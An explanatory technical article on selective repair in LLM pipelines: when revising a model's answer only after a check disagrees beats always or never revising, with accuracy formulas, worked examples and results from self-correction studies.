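# Selective repair in LLM pipelines: revising an answer only when checks disagree

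## What selective repair is, and why revising every answer can do harm

Selective repair is a way of building a question-answering system around a large language model (LLM). The system has the model answer once, checks that answer by some other means, and asks for a revision only when the check and the answer disagree. The alternative is always-on self-correction, in which the model reviews every answer it gives. Being selective makes sense because a revision can spoil a right answer as well as fix a wrong one.

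A question from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school maths problems, illustrates both selective repair and the harm that revising every answer can do. Terry eats two yogurts a day, and yogurts cost $5 for four. How much does he spend in 30 days? He needs 60 yogurts, or 15 packs of four, which cost $75.

Suppose the model answers $37.50. A short program, written from the question alone, solves the same problem and prints 75. The numbers differ, so the system sends the question, the answer and the program's output back to the model. The model's second answer is $75, which matches the program, and the system delivers it. If the model had answered $75 the first time, the program's output would have matched, and the system would have delivered the answer without revising it.

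Always-on self-correction gets into trouble in cases like the second run. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) put this question to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, and its first answer was $75. They then told it to review its answer and find problems, as they did after every answer. Although nothing but this request counted against $75, GPT-3.5 came up with a problem, multiplied $2.50 a day by 15 (half the number of days) and changed its answer to $37.50.

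### The parts of the pipeline

The draft is the model's first answer. A check is any procedure that tests the draft without access to the correct answer, such as the program above, a second sample from the same model, or a different model's opinion. The gate is the rule that determines, from the check results, whether to attempt a repair. In the yogurt example, the gate was "repair if the numbers differ". The repair is the step that produces a revised or replacement answer, and the acceptance rule determines whether that answer replaces the draft. In the yogurt example, the new answer had to agree with the program.

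Checks can be wrong too. If the program and the draft misread the question in the same way, they agree, and the pipeline leaves a wrong answer unrevised. If only the program is wrong, the pipeline tries to repair a correct answer. A disagreement shows that at least one of the two is wrong, but not which.

A mediocre gate can still be useful. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses the model's own verdict on its answer as the gate. The gate flagged 75.7% of the wrong answers it saw and passed 74.9% of the correct ones. By the end, the system had fixed 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and broken 3.9% of the initially correct ones. Because these percentages apply to different groups, the net effect depends on what share of the drafts were right to begin with. With three right drafts for every wrong one, the fixes and breakages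 would roughly cancel out.

### Four things a revision can do

A draft can be right or wrong, and so can its revision, so there are four possible outcomes. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls them correct preserved, harmful flip, helpful flip and persistent error. Huang and colleagues printed transcripts that include examples of the first three. GPT-3.5 correctly counted 260 sheep in one problem and kept that answer after reviewing it. The yogurt question is an example of a harmful flip. A problem about party bags shows a helpful flip, because the draft allowed for absent guests twice and got $18, and the revision corrected this to $24. Persistent error, where both the draft and the revision are wrong, is the most common outcome on hard questions.

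Only the two flips change accuracy, and they can offset each other, so overall accuracy may not show how often each happens. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise all their answers and counted the four outcomes separately. Their figures for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 are below. SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions.

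| Task (% of all questions) | Correct, stays correct | Correct, becomes wrong | Wrong, becomes correct | Wrong, stays wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 6.4 | 75.6 → 93.6 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 21.75 | 13.25 | 12.75 | 52.25 | 35.0 → 34.5 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 78.0 | 11.0 → 13.5 |

On SAT, revision corrected wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. On BBEH, accuracy hardly changed, yet the answers to 26% of the questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On HLE, accuracy rose by 2.5 points even though revision spoiled more than three quarters of the answers that had been right. With accuracy at 11% on multiple choice, much of this is probably one guess replacing another. Anyone who logged only accuracy would conclude that revision did nothing on BBEH and helped a little on HLE.

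Revision can also change a correct answer without making it wrong. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its sheep count, the new text began with an apology for a mistake, followed by the same sum, a statement that there were no problems, and another apology. This is a needless modification, which means any change to a draft that was already correct, whether or not the result is still correct. Damage is the narrower case in which the correct draft becomes wrong. Needless modification without damage seems to be common. Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *The ART of LLM Refinement*, found that in 80% of cases the refined solution had the same final answer as the draft. For a maths answer, this wastes some computation. It is worse for a long document, because somebody may have to reread the altered passages, and a score based on final answers won't reflect the change.

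On tasks with no single right answer, constant rewriting can do harm that the four outcomes don't capture. Stav and colleagues also had their models play Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and another guesses the words it points to. Given the chance to revise, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved. Stav and colleagues suggest treating a revision rate that high as a warning sign about the prompt or the task. This seems sensible, since anyone can measure the rate without knowing the correct answers.

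### Deciding before the revision or after it

The gate and the acceptance rule both protect correct drafts, but at different moments. The gate acts before a revision exists, so whenever it stays shut the system avoids the computation needed to generate one. The acceptance rule acts afterwards, so it has more information because it can compare two answers, but the system has already generated the second. Zhang stresses that a rule that generates the revision first and then chooses cannot be credited with a gate's savings. Those savings also shrink if the gate's checks take as much computation as the revision they prevent. A gate that stays shut on a wrong draft gives up any chance of a fix, while an acceptance rule can discard a fix the system has already generated.

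A pipeline can have both a gate and an acceptance rule. ART, built by Shridhar and colleagues, is an early example. Its gate is a smaller model, the Asker, which generates sub-questions about the draft and checks whether the draft answers them. If it does, the pipeline returns the draft unchanged. Otherwise, the large model uses the sub-questions to revise the draft. A third model, the Truster, then serves as the acceptance rule by ranking the draft and the revision to select the final answer.

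On GSM8K, 59.74% of the first drafts from Meta's LLaMA 70B were correct. Accuracy was 59.07% after self-refinement, or 59.83% when self-refinement used sub-questions. It rose to 62.74% when a 13-billion-parameter model, the Asker, decided which drafts to revise, and to 63.85% when the Truster also decided whether to accept each revision. Most of the improvement therefore came from the Asker. But the Asker had been trained on thousands of GSM8K answers marked right or wrong, while LLaMA 70B had no comparable training for reviewing its own answers, so the result supports using a well-trained model to choose which drafts to revise, not just any model.

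Newer gates still often send drafts to repair. In *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), a study of financial question answering, the gate sent 44% to 63% of drafts to repair, depending on the dataset. The pipeline scored 0.8 to 1.5 points higher than one that repaired every draft, on a measure of how many of a question's requirements the answer met.

### From Self-Refine to the Kamoi survey

Revising every answer became a standard pattern with *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). In this method, one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and uses the feedback to rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, this improved results by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from tasks such as making a dialogue reply more engaging or code more readable, while maths results improved by between 0 and 0.2 points.

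Madaan and colleagues traced the poor maths result to the feedback step. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose to 5 points or more. The rewriting step could evidently fix some wrong answers once they had been identified.

This weakness was the main finding of Huang and colleagues, who tested intrinsic self-correction on maths, common-sense and multi-step factual questions. They defined it as revision that relies only on the model's own abilities, with no outside feedback. On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4 first answered 191 correctly (95.5%), but the number fell to 183 (91.5%) after one round of review and 178 (89.0%) after two. Only nine of its first answers were wrong, so revision had far more right answers to change than errors to fix, as is generally the case with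 good models. Good models may also find their remaining errors harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the strongest of three models, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the two weaker ones corrected 26.8% and 29.1%.

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%; without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. The correct answers served as a perfect gate. No deployed system can have one, but the experiment shows how much of the benefit of revision depends on leaving right answers alone.

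Other gains came from weak first prompts. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write text that used every word on a list, but the prompt for the draft didn't make this requirement clear. When Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction, the drafts covered 81.8% of the words, compared with 67.0% for the revised texts in the original study. Revising the new drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that the main difficulty is producing reliable feedback. Models can usually refine an answer when they have such feedback. The survey found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. Correction did work where reliable outside feedback existed, where developers had trained models on large amounts of correction data, and on a few tasks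 whose answers are unusually easy to verify.

Later results are more mixed. Stav and colleagues found that newer models do gain on average from unaided revision, mainly on easily verified tasks. In Zhang's comparison, however, always revising still lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task pairs.

### What the second pass knows that the first did not

These mixed results are easier to understand if we consider what information the revision adds. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) judges a revision by whether the second pass has information that the first lacked. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only the question, its own draft and an instruction to reconsider, so any information missing from the first pass is still missing. Huang and colleagues argue that the extra instruction may even pull the model away from an answer that was already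 its best response to the question.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much of this reconsidering unprompted. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of these models did after a first candidate answer appeared in their reasoning on five sets of maths problems. Over 90% of the later reflections confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

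Revising an answer without new information can still help when the answer can be checked against the question itself. Finding values that satisfy a long logical formula is hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the clauses one at a time. On these satisfiability (SAT) problems, revision corrected about 66% of the original errors on average, and at most 2.1% of all items went from correct to wrong. On BBEH and HLE, up to 13.25% of all items went from correct to wrong.

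Correction with outside evidence, such as a search result or a program's output, gives the second pass information that the first lacked. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested the same correction procedure with and without external tools. On HotpotQA questions, which require the model to combine several facts, ChatGPT's answers had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) of 42.8 before correction, 46.1 after correction without a search engine, and 52.9 after correction with one. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap for another method, Reflexion. Averaged over several models, scores on GSM8K fell by 18.8 points without tools and rose by 3.4 with them. The paper adds that Reflexion was designed to use tools, so the version without them was probably at a disadvantage.

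However, correction can lower accuracy even when the model has outside evidence. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, solved the simple word problems in SVAMP by writing small programs. Correction lowered its accuracy from 84.0% to 80.7%, whether or not it received the result of running its program. One likely reason is that a program based on a misread question runs without error but prints the wrong number.

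## Working out whether a repair step will pay

Three numbers determine whether revising every draft raises accuracy. Draft accuracy (a) is the share of drafts that are correct. The correction rate (r) is the share of wrong drafts that a repair makes correct, and the damage rate (d) is the share of correct drafts that a repair makes wrong.

Wrong drafts make up a share 1 − a of the total. If the pipeline repairs them all, it fixes a share r of them, which comes to (1 − a)r of all questions. Correct drafts make up a share a, and repairing them all breaks a share d, which comes to ad of all questions. The change in accuracy is the difference:

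net gain from always revising = (1 − a)r − ad

The formula counts answers and assumes nothing about how models behave, so it holds exactly on any set of questions where a, r and d have all been measured. Repair raises accuracy only if r is more than a/(1 − a) times d. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this multiplier rises steeply, from 3 when 75% of drafts are correct to 19 when 95% are. Since r can't exceed 100%, a repair step that breaks more than one in 19 correct answers will lower accuracy when 95% of drafts are correct, even if it fixes every wrong one.

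Two results from Zhang show how much the accuracy of the first drafts matters. Revision fixed 35.0% of the wrong drafts from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, and the same share from the larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It broke 19.1% of the smaller model's correct drafts and only 5.4% of the larger model's, yet the smaller model's accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger model's fell 1.1. Only 17% of the smaller model's drafts were correct, so revision had few to break. The larger model started at 89%, so revision would have had to fix about 46% of its wrong drafts to break even.

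### Adding a gate

A gate brings in two more numbers. The detection rate (t) is the share of wrong drafts that the gate sends to repair, and the false-alarm rate (u) is the share of correct drafts that it sends. Each term of the formula shrinks accordingly:

net gain with a gate = (1 − a)tr − aud

Setting t and u to 1 gives the formula for always revising, and setting both to 0 gives never revising. For the gain to be positive, (1 − a)tr has to exceed aud. Dividing both sides by u(1 − a)r gives the break-even condition:

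t/u > ad/((1 − a)r)

The left side describes only the gate. It is how many times more likely the gate is to fire on a wrong draft than on a correct one. The right side, which Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) call λ in *The Calibration Floor*, depends only on the drafts and the repair step. If λ is below 1, revising every draft already gives a net gain. If λ is above 1, revising every draft gives a net loss, and selective repair gives a net gain only if the left side is greater than λ. A gate that fires at random has t equal to u, so it can't turn that loss into a gain.

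The firing rate (q), which is the share of all drafts sent to repair, determines how many repairs the system has to pay for:

q = (1 − a)t + au

Strictly, r and d in the gated formula are the rates among the drafts that the gate sends for revision. Rates measured once, by revising every draft, may not hold for every gate. Chen and colleagues note that their simple condition holds only if the two rates stay roughly constant as the gate becomes stricter. Zhang observes that spotting a wrong answer and predicting a useful revision are different tasks, and that an uncertain draft may still be wrong after a second attempt. If a gate mostly catches errors that the model can't fix, its r will be lower than the one measured on all drafts.

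### A thousand questions

Suppose a pipeline drafts answers to 1,000 questions and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. With a correction rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%, revising every draft fixes 60 of the wrong ones (30% of 200) and breaks 80 of the correct ones (10% of 800), so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

A gate that flags 70% of wrong drafts and 15% of correct ones sends 140 wrong drafts and 120 correct ones to repair, 260 in all. The repair step fixes 42 of the 140 and breaks 12 of the 120, a net gain of 30 correct answers that raises accuracy to 83%. The gate misses 18 of the 60 possible fixes but prevents 68 of the 80 breakages.

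Suppose a better model then raises draft accuracy to 95% while every other rate stays the same. The fractions in the last row are averages.

| Draft accuracy | Policy | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts repaired | Fixed | Broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Always revise | 200 | 800 | 60 | 80 | 78.0% |
| 80% | Gate | 140 | 120 | 42 | 12 | 83.0% |
| 95% | Always revise | 50 | 950 | 15 | 95 | 87.0% |
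| 95% | Gate | 35 | 142.5 | 10.5 | 14.25 | 94.6% |

The same gate now loses almost four answers per thousand. Its error rates haven't changed, but fewer of the drafts are wrong. The share of drafts sent to repair that are wrong falls from just over half at 80% accuracy to about a fifth at 95%, because the gate now sends 15% of the 950 correct drafts (about 143) and 70% of the 50 wrong ones (35).

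The break-even condition leads to the same conclusion. The gate is 4.7 times as likely to fire on a wrong draft as on a correct one. To break even, it needs a ratio of only 1.33 at 80% accuracy, but 6.33 at 95%. At 95%, each extra percentage point of false alarms breaks 0.95 answers per thousand, while each extra point of detection fixes only 0.15, so reducing false alarms should be the first priority in improving this gate. Cutting them from 15% to 11% would bring the gate to about break-even, and cutting them to 5% would produce a gain of nearly six answers per thousand.

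Even a perfect gate, which catches every error and never raises a false alarm, gains only (1 − a)r. That is 60 answers per thousand at 80% accuracy and 15 at 95%. Chen and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested gates that used a model's own confidence, mostly on models of up to 12 billion parameters. The smallest models made many errors, but their confidence was too poor a guide to which answers were wrong. The more capable models' confidence was a better guide, but revision hardly changed their answers, so a gate had little to select. Only one combination of model and task looked even marginally worthwhile. This is discouraging for gates without outside information, but it is weak evidence about gates that use a program or a search result.

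A gate can also meet the break-even condition but improve accuracy too little to be worthwhile. A gate that catches 2% of errors and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of correct drafts has a ratio of 20, which is comfortably above break-even at 95% accuracy, but it would gain only about one correct answer per 5,000 questions. Chen and colleagues therefore count a gate as worthwhile only if it adds at least one percentage point, a threshold they fixed in advance.

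### Revise everything, nothing, or only some drafts

A gate has to beat always revising as well as never revising. It does so if the repairs it blocks would have broken more answers than they fixed. The blocked fixes come to (1 − a)(1 − t)r and the blocked breakages to a(1 − u)d, so the gate is the best of the three policies when

(1 − t)/(1 − u) < ad/((1 − a)r) < t/u

The gate in the example is worth using when draft accuracy is between about 51% and 93%. Below 51%, the gate blocks too many fixes, and revising every draft works better. Above 93%, it is better to deliver every draft unrevised.

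Doctors face the same choice when a diagnostic test is imperfect. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) describe Pauker and Kassirer's method for calculating two threshold probabilities of disease. A patient whose probability is below the lower threshold should go untreated even if the test would come back positive, and one whose probability is above the upper threshold should be treated even if it would come back negative. Testing makes sense only between the two thresholds, and perhaps not close to either one if the test is costly or harmful. In a repair pipeline, a wrong draft corresponds to the disease, the repair to the treatment and the gate to the test.

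Some checks produce a probability p that a draft is correct, not just a verdict. Repairing that draft has a (1 − p)r chance of fixing it and a pd chance of breaking it, so repair is worthwhile when p is below r/(r + d). Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this boundary in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* to decide whether an agent should repair its plan again or commit to it.

With a correction rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%, the boundary is 75%. A draft with a 60% chance of being correct is therefore still worth repairing, because a repair is three times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to break a correct one. A gate that fired only when a draft was probably wrong would miss some useful repairs. Wu and colleagues point out that errors in the check don't move the boundary but make it harder to tell which side of it a draft is on.

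The same reasoning works for partly correct answers. *When Self-Verification Hurts* treats an answer as a list of required facts and compares the missing facts a repair would recover with the correct ones it would lose. Repair is worthwhile once the share of missing facts is high enough, given recovery and loss rates estimated on a separate set of drafts.

### Measured fixes and breakages

Reitich measured both rates by recording whether each answer was correct before and after an extra model call. In one experiment, two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solved the same 500 arithmetic problems independently. Each then solved them again with the other's worked solution in its prompt.

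Llama 3.2 started with 419 correct answers out of 500. When it was shown Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral started with only 173 correct answers. When it was shown Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 errors and changed 10 correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

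The starting accuracy and the quality of the help both contributed to this contrast, and the formula separates their effects. Llama's correction and damage rates were 39.5% and 27.2%. Those rates would have produced a net gain on Mistral's drafts, with about 129 fixes and 47 breakages, so Llama's accuracy fell partly because so many of its drafts were already correct. Mistral's much better rates would also have produced a net gain on Llama's drafts, with about 65 fixes and 24 breakages. A weaker model's full solution can therefore badly reduce a strong model's accuracy, even when it helps with some of the questions the strong model got wrong.

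Reitich also used the formula to decide in advance whether to revise. When Mistral helped Llama, the rates from two batches of problems predicted a loss in accuracy at all five levels of difficulty in a third batch, so the rule was to leave the drafts alone. Averaged over the three ways of choosing the third batch, this kept accuracy at 84.9%, compared with 64.9% when the help was applied every time. The rule never identified a group of problems worth revising, but it was still valuable because it prevented a harmful step without needing a gate.

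Extra context can do similar harm to code. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python tasks, and 357 passed their tests. When Reitich had it revise the passing programs, 28 stopped passing. When the prompt also included helper material generated by Mistral, 100 stopped passing. The damage rate rose from 7.8% to 28.0%, although the tasks, starting programs and core instruction were the same.

The experiment covered only programs that already worked, so it doesn't show how many failing programs the helper material might have fixed. Based on its results, a pipeline that revised all 960 programs would have to fix 28 of the 603 failing ones to break even without the helper material, and 100 with it.

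Changing only the order of the material can change the rates. In another test, Qwen 2.5 chose between four answers that Llama 3.2 had given to each of 200 GSM8K questions, with the first answer serving as the draft. With the draft at the top of the list, the estimated correction rate was 25.5% and the damage rate 1.7%. After Reitich shuffled the lists, the rates were 34.9% and 8.4%. Qwen kept the draft 79% of the time before the shuffle and 28% afterward. Final accuracy went from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of five questions that could easily be chance. Because neither rate is fixed for a given model, anyone who changes the repair prompt has to measure both again.

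Revising every answer can raise accuracy even when most drafts are already correct, provided revision breaks few of the correct ones. In Stav and colleagues' results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on multiple-choice BBEH questions, 84% of drafts were correct. Revision fixed 25% of the wrong drafts and broke 3.5% of the correct ones, so accuracy rose by about one percentage point. At those rates, revising every draft would raise accuracy as long as draft accuracy was below about 88%.

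### Why accuracy before and after is not enough

Most published results give only the accuracy before and after revision, which isn't enough to work out the two rates. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200. Revision must have broken eight more answers than it fixed, and only nine drafts were wrong to begin with. Reitich calculates that revision could therefore have fixed anywhere from 0 to 9 answers and broken anywhere from 8 to 17.

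The published totals are equally consistent with both ends of that range, which call for opposite decisions. If revision fixed nothing and broke eight answers, no gate could have produced a gain, and the only sensible policy was to leave the drafts alone. If it fixed all nine errors and broke 17 correct answers, a perfect gate would have scored 200 out of 200.

Knowing how a procedure works can narrow the range of fixes and breakages that could explain a change in score. GPT-4's score rose from 191 to 195 when the correct answers served as the gate. That gate rules out breakages, so Reitich concludes that revision fixed exactly four drafts. For ordinary revision, the only way to count fixes and breakages is to log each answer before and after. Zhang did this for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose score on GSM8K fell from 1,220 to 1,216 out of 1,319, and found 27 fixes and 31 breakages.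 OLMo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 533 both times, and none of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Even a complete log can mislead if the scoring program can't read some of the answers. If a draft hits its length limit before stating a final number, the scorer marks it wrong. If the revision then states the correct number, the log records a fix, although the model may already have had the right answer when it wrote the draft. Chen and colleagues found that on 12 combinations of model and task with many unreadable answers, these scoring errors had a larger effect than actual changes of answer. Switching between two sets of prompts, one of which often caused truncated output, turned an apparent harm from revision into an apparent gain.

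Counting unreadable drafts separately before calculating r and d helps in deciding whether to build a repair step, because a longer length limit or a stricter output format may achieve the same improvement for less.

### Putting a price on damage and computation

So far, one broken answer has cancelled one fixed answer, and repairs have been free. To relax both assumptions, let w be the number of fixes needed to make up for one breakage, and let k be the cost of one repair, measured in fixed answers. The value of a gated pipeline, compared with never revising, becomes

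(1 − a)tr − w·aud − kq

Zhang proposes weights of this kind but tests only the case where damage and correction count equally and computation has no weight. Wu and colleagues include a minimum gain that a repair must exceed, which can account for the resources it uses, but they set it to zero in all their experiments. The arithmetic for other weights is simple, but there is little evidence yet on how pipelines perform under them.

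If only the delivered answer matters, w should be 1, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether the draft was wrong or the repair spoiled it. A higher w makes sense if people have already seen the draft or built on it, as with a working program that other code depends on. It also makes sense if the errors that repairs introduce are harder to notice than errors in drafts.

Whether a higher weight changes the decision depends on the ratio of fixes to breakages. In the 80% example, the gate produced 42 fixes and 12 breakages, a ratio of 3.5, so it is still worth using with w at 2 but not with w at 5. Always revising is already a net loss in that example, and a higher weight makes the loss larger. In the tests by Stav and colleagues, revision broke none of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers on the SAT task, so no weight on breakages would have counted against it there.

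Every repair also uses computation, even if it leaves the answer unchanged. The gate in the 80% example triggered 260 repairs for a net gain of 30 correct answers, or nearly nine repairs for each extra correct answer. If an extra correct answer isn't worth that much computation, the repairs aren't worth making. Running the check on all 1,000 drafts takes additional computation.

For a single draft, the boundary moves from r/(r + d) to (r − k)/(r + wd). With the example's rates, it falls from 75% to 50% if a breakage counts as three fixes (w = 3), and to 62.5% if a repair costs a twentieth of a fixed answer's value (k = 0.05). At k = 0.3, the boundary reaches zero. Even a draft that is certainly wrong then isn't worth repairing, because a repair has only a 30% chance of fixing it.

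Needless revisions can also reduce the benefit of a repair step. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training reward that ranks the possible results of a revision. Fixing a wrong answer ranks highest, followed by revising a wrong answer without fixing it, revising a correct answer that stays correct, and finally breaking a correct answer. In the 80% example, 108 correct drafts go through repair and stay correct. If rereading each one offset a tenth of the benefit of fixing an answer, those drafts would offset more than a third of the gate's net gain.

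Few teams will know their exact value of w, but they may not need to. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain how medical researchers handle the same problem. The researchers calculate a test's net benefit across a range of plausible weights, compare it with treating everyone and treating no one, and recommend the test if it comes out best throughout that range. Leaving computation aside, the gate in the 80% example beats both always revising and never revising for any w between about 0.26 and 3.5. A team that knew only that a breakage matters as much as one to three fixes could therefore choose the gate.

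## Choosing the check that triggers a repair

The break-even condition takes the gate's detection and false-alarm rates as given, but both depend on which check the gate uses. The correction rate also depends on the check, because some checks supply a fact the repair step can use, such as the right value from a database, while others show only that the draft is doubtful.

### What it means for checks to disagree

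"The checks disagree" can mean three things. Several samples from one model can differ, a check can contradict the draft, or two checks can contradict each other. The yogurt question shows that these events don't always occur together. Suppose the correct answer is $75 and the pipeline has two checks, one being a second sample from the model and the other being the program.

| Draft | Second sample | Program | Samples differ? | A check contradicts the draft? | Checks contradict each other? |
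|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | $75 | 75 | No | No | No |
| $37.50 | $37.50 | 75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $37.50 | $75 | 75 | Yes | Yes | No |
| $37.50 | $37.50 | 37.50 | No | No | No |

In the third row, both checks reject the draft, which is the strongest evidence of an error that these two checks can give. But a rule that triggers a repair only when the checks disagree with each other would leave the draft unrevised. A sensible rule therefore compares each check with the draft and triggers a repair when all of them reject it.

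When only one check rejects the draft, as in the second row, the decision to repair depends on how reliable each check is. In the last row, everything agrees on a wrong answer, so no rule based on disagreement can catch it.

It isn't always obvious whether a detector responds to two checks disagreeing or to a check disagreeing with the draft. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of models that count objects in pictures. One classifier predicts the true count, another predicts the count that the model will state, and some of their detectors fire when the two predictions differ. In effect, a check is contradicting the draft, because the second classifier, though formally a check itself, stands in for the draft.

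### Deterministic checks

A deterministic check is a program that applies fixed rules. It might recalculate the equations in a maths draft, compare units, run a type checker or tests on code, or look up a stated fact in a database. Such checks usually take little computation because they don't need another call to a model.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested a check of this kind by giving four models 528 prompts that asked for facts about substances, such as molecular formulas and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). Their program finds each claim by matching text patterns, links it to the named substance, and runs the least demanding test that can settle it. Syntax rules settled 40.9% of the checkable claims, identity lookups in databases settled 48.7%, and tables of known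 properties settled the rest. When a claim fails, the pipeline gives the model the reference value and asks again.

Among the molecular formulas that models committed to, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. Repair fixed 80% to 97% of the errors that the program flagged, whatever the type of claim, but the share of errors flagged varied far more. The program caught 82% of wrong formulas but only 19% of wrong formation energies. The error rate for formation energies fell only from 31% to 24%.

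Polat and colleagues derive the same accounting formula for a gated pipeline, written in terms of errors. With 22% of drafts wrong, 82% of errors detected, 97% of detected errors corrected and negligible damage, the formula predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, close to the 4% they observed.

A check can miss errors because the program can't read the form in which the model writes its claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its molecular formulas wrong, but the pipeline detected almost none of these errors and left them in place, because the model wrote the numbers as special subscript characters that the program couldn't read. Even for the four main models, detection was lower in live runs than on saved drafts, partly because a model has to restate its claim in a form that the program recognises.

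A check can also use the wrong reference value. The program flagged 116 band gaps (an electronic property of materials), and 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database held values from a calculation method that underestimates band gaps by 1 to 2 electronvolts. A repair would have replaced good numbers with worse ones. Accepting either kind of value removed all the apparent errors.

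A check may test something that doesn't affect the answer. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks in which the final answer depended on a checkable fact, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula. The program raised flags in 58% of cases, but 203 of the 205 flags audited concerned claims that didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell from 83% to 80%, which could be chance. When the researchers extended the check to the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%, mostly because one model, Qwen3-235B, went from 73% to 100%.

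### Disagreement among samples

When no reference exists, a pipeline can sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they vary. One of the detectors in the chemistry study takes eight samples and fires when the most common answer appears in no more than two of them. Semantic entropy refines this approach by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the samples spread across the groups. Both methods require several extra answers to every question, including those the model got right the first time.

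This trigger works best on errors that come from guessing. On saved drafts, it caught 67% of wrong formation energies, while the database check caught 31%. The trigger misses errors that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected trivia and science questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its draft and in all 15 further samples. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

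Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that repeated across samples. Other triggers were also less accurate on repeated errors, though the drop was smaller. Varying errors became rarer as models grew, but repeated errors did not, so sample disagreement may catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve.

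How often a model repeats an error probably depends on the subject. Polat and colleagues expected their models to repeat the same wrong formulas for rare compounds, but the sampled answers varied, and checking for disagreement caught 86% of those errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may cause some repeated errors. An obscure compound is less likely to have a popular wrong formula.

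The opposite failure is a false alarm on a correct answer, which was a serious problem in the chemistry study. The database check missed most wrong formation energies, so Polat and colleagues added a second check for sample disagreement on the answers that had passed the first. Detection rose from 19% to 94–95% where the program could read the values, but accuracy did not improve and may have fallen slightly.

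For Claude Sonnet 5, the second stage flagged 94% of all formation energies and 94% of the correct ones. The samples varied whether or not the draft was right. Detection and false-alarm rates were therefore about equal, as they would be if values were flagged at random, and only 28% of the flagged values were wrong.

### Why a bare flag leads to another wrong value

Besides the false alarms, repairs often failed after a flag from the second stage. Only 46% of the regenerated answers became correct, compared with 80% to 97% when the flag came with a reference value.

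A model might get a compound's formation energy right in one attempt out of five, with samples that disagree enough to trigger a repair. If the repair is just another draw from the same model, it has the same one-in-five chance of being right as the draft. It corrects a wrong draft in 16% of cases and replaces a right draft with a wrong answer in another 16%.

Repair raises accuracy only if the check triggers more often on wrong drafts than on right ones for a given compound, or if the second attempt has something the first lacked. Scatter meets neither condition, because it shows that the question is hard for the model, not that this particular draft is wrong, and it gives the second attempt nothing new. If the model never learned the value, its chance of being right is near zero on every attempt, and a retry replaces one wrong number with another.

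Having the model examine its own draft more thoroughly doesn't supply the missing value either. In the chemistry study, self-critique made 55 correct formation energies wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones. Polat and colleagues also tried Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions about its draft and answers them separately before revising. It took four calls per question and lowered the error rate for formulas only from 21.7% to 18.8%. As *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* explains, answering separately makes the model less dependent on the draft's wording, but the answers still come from the same memory.

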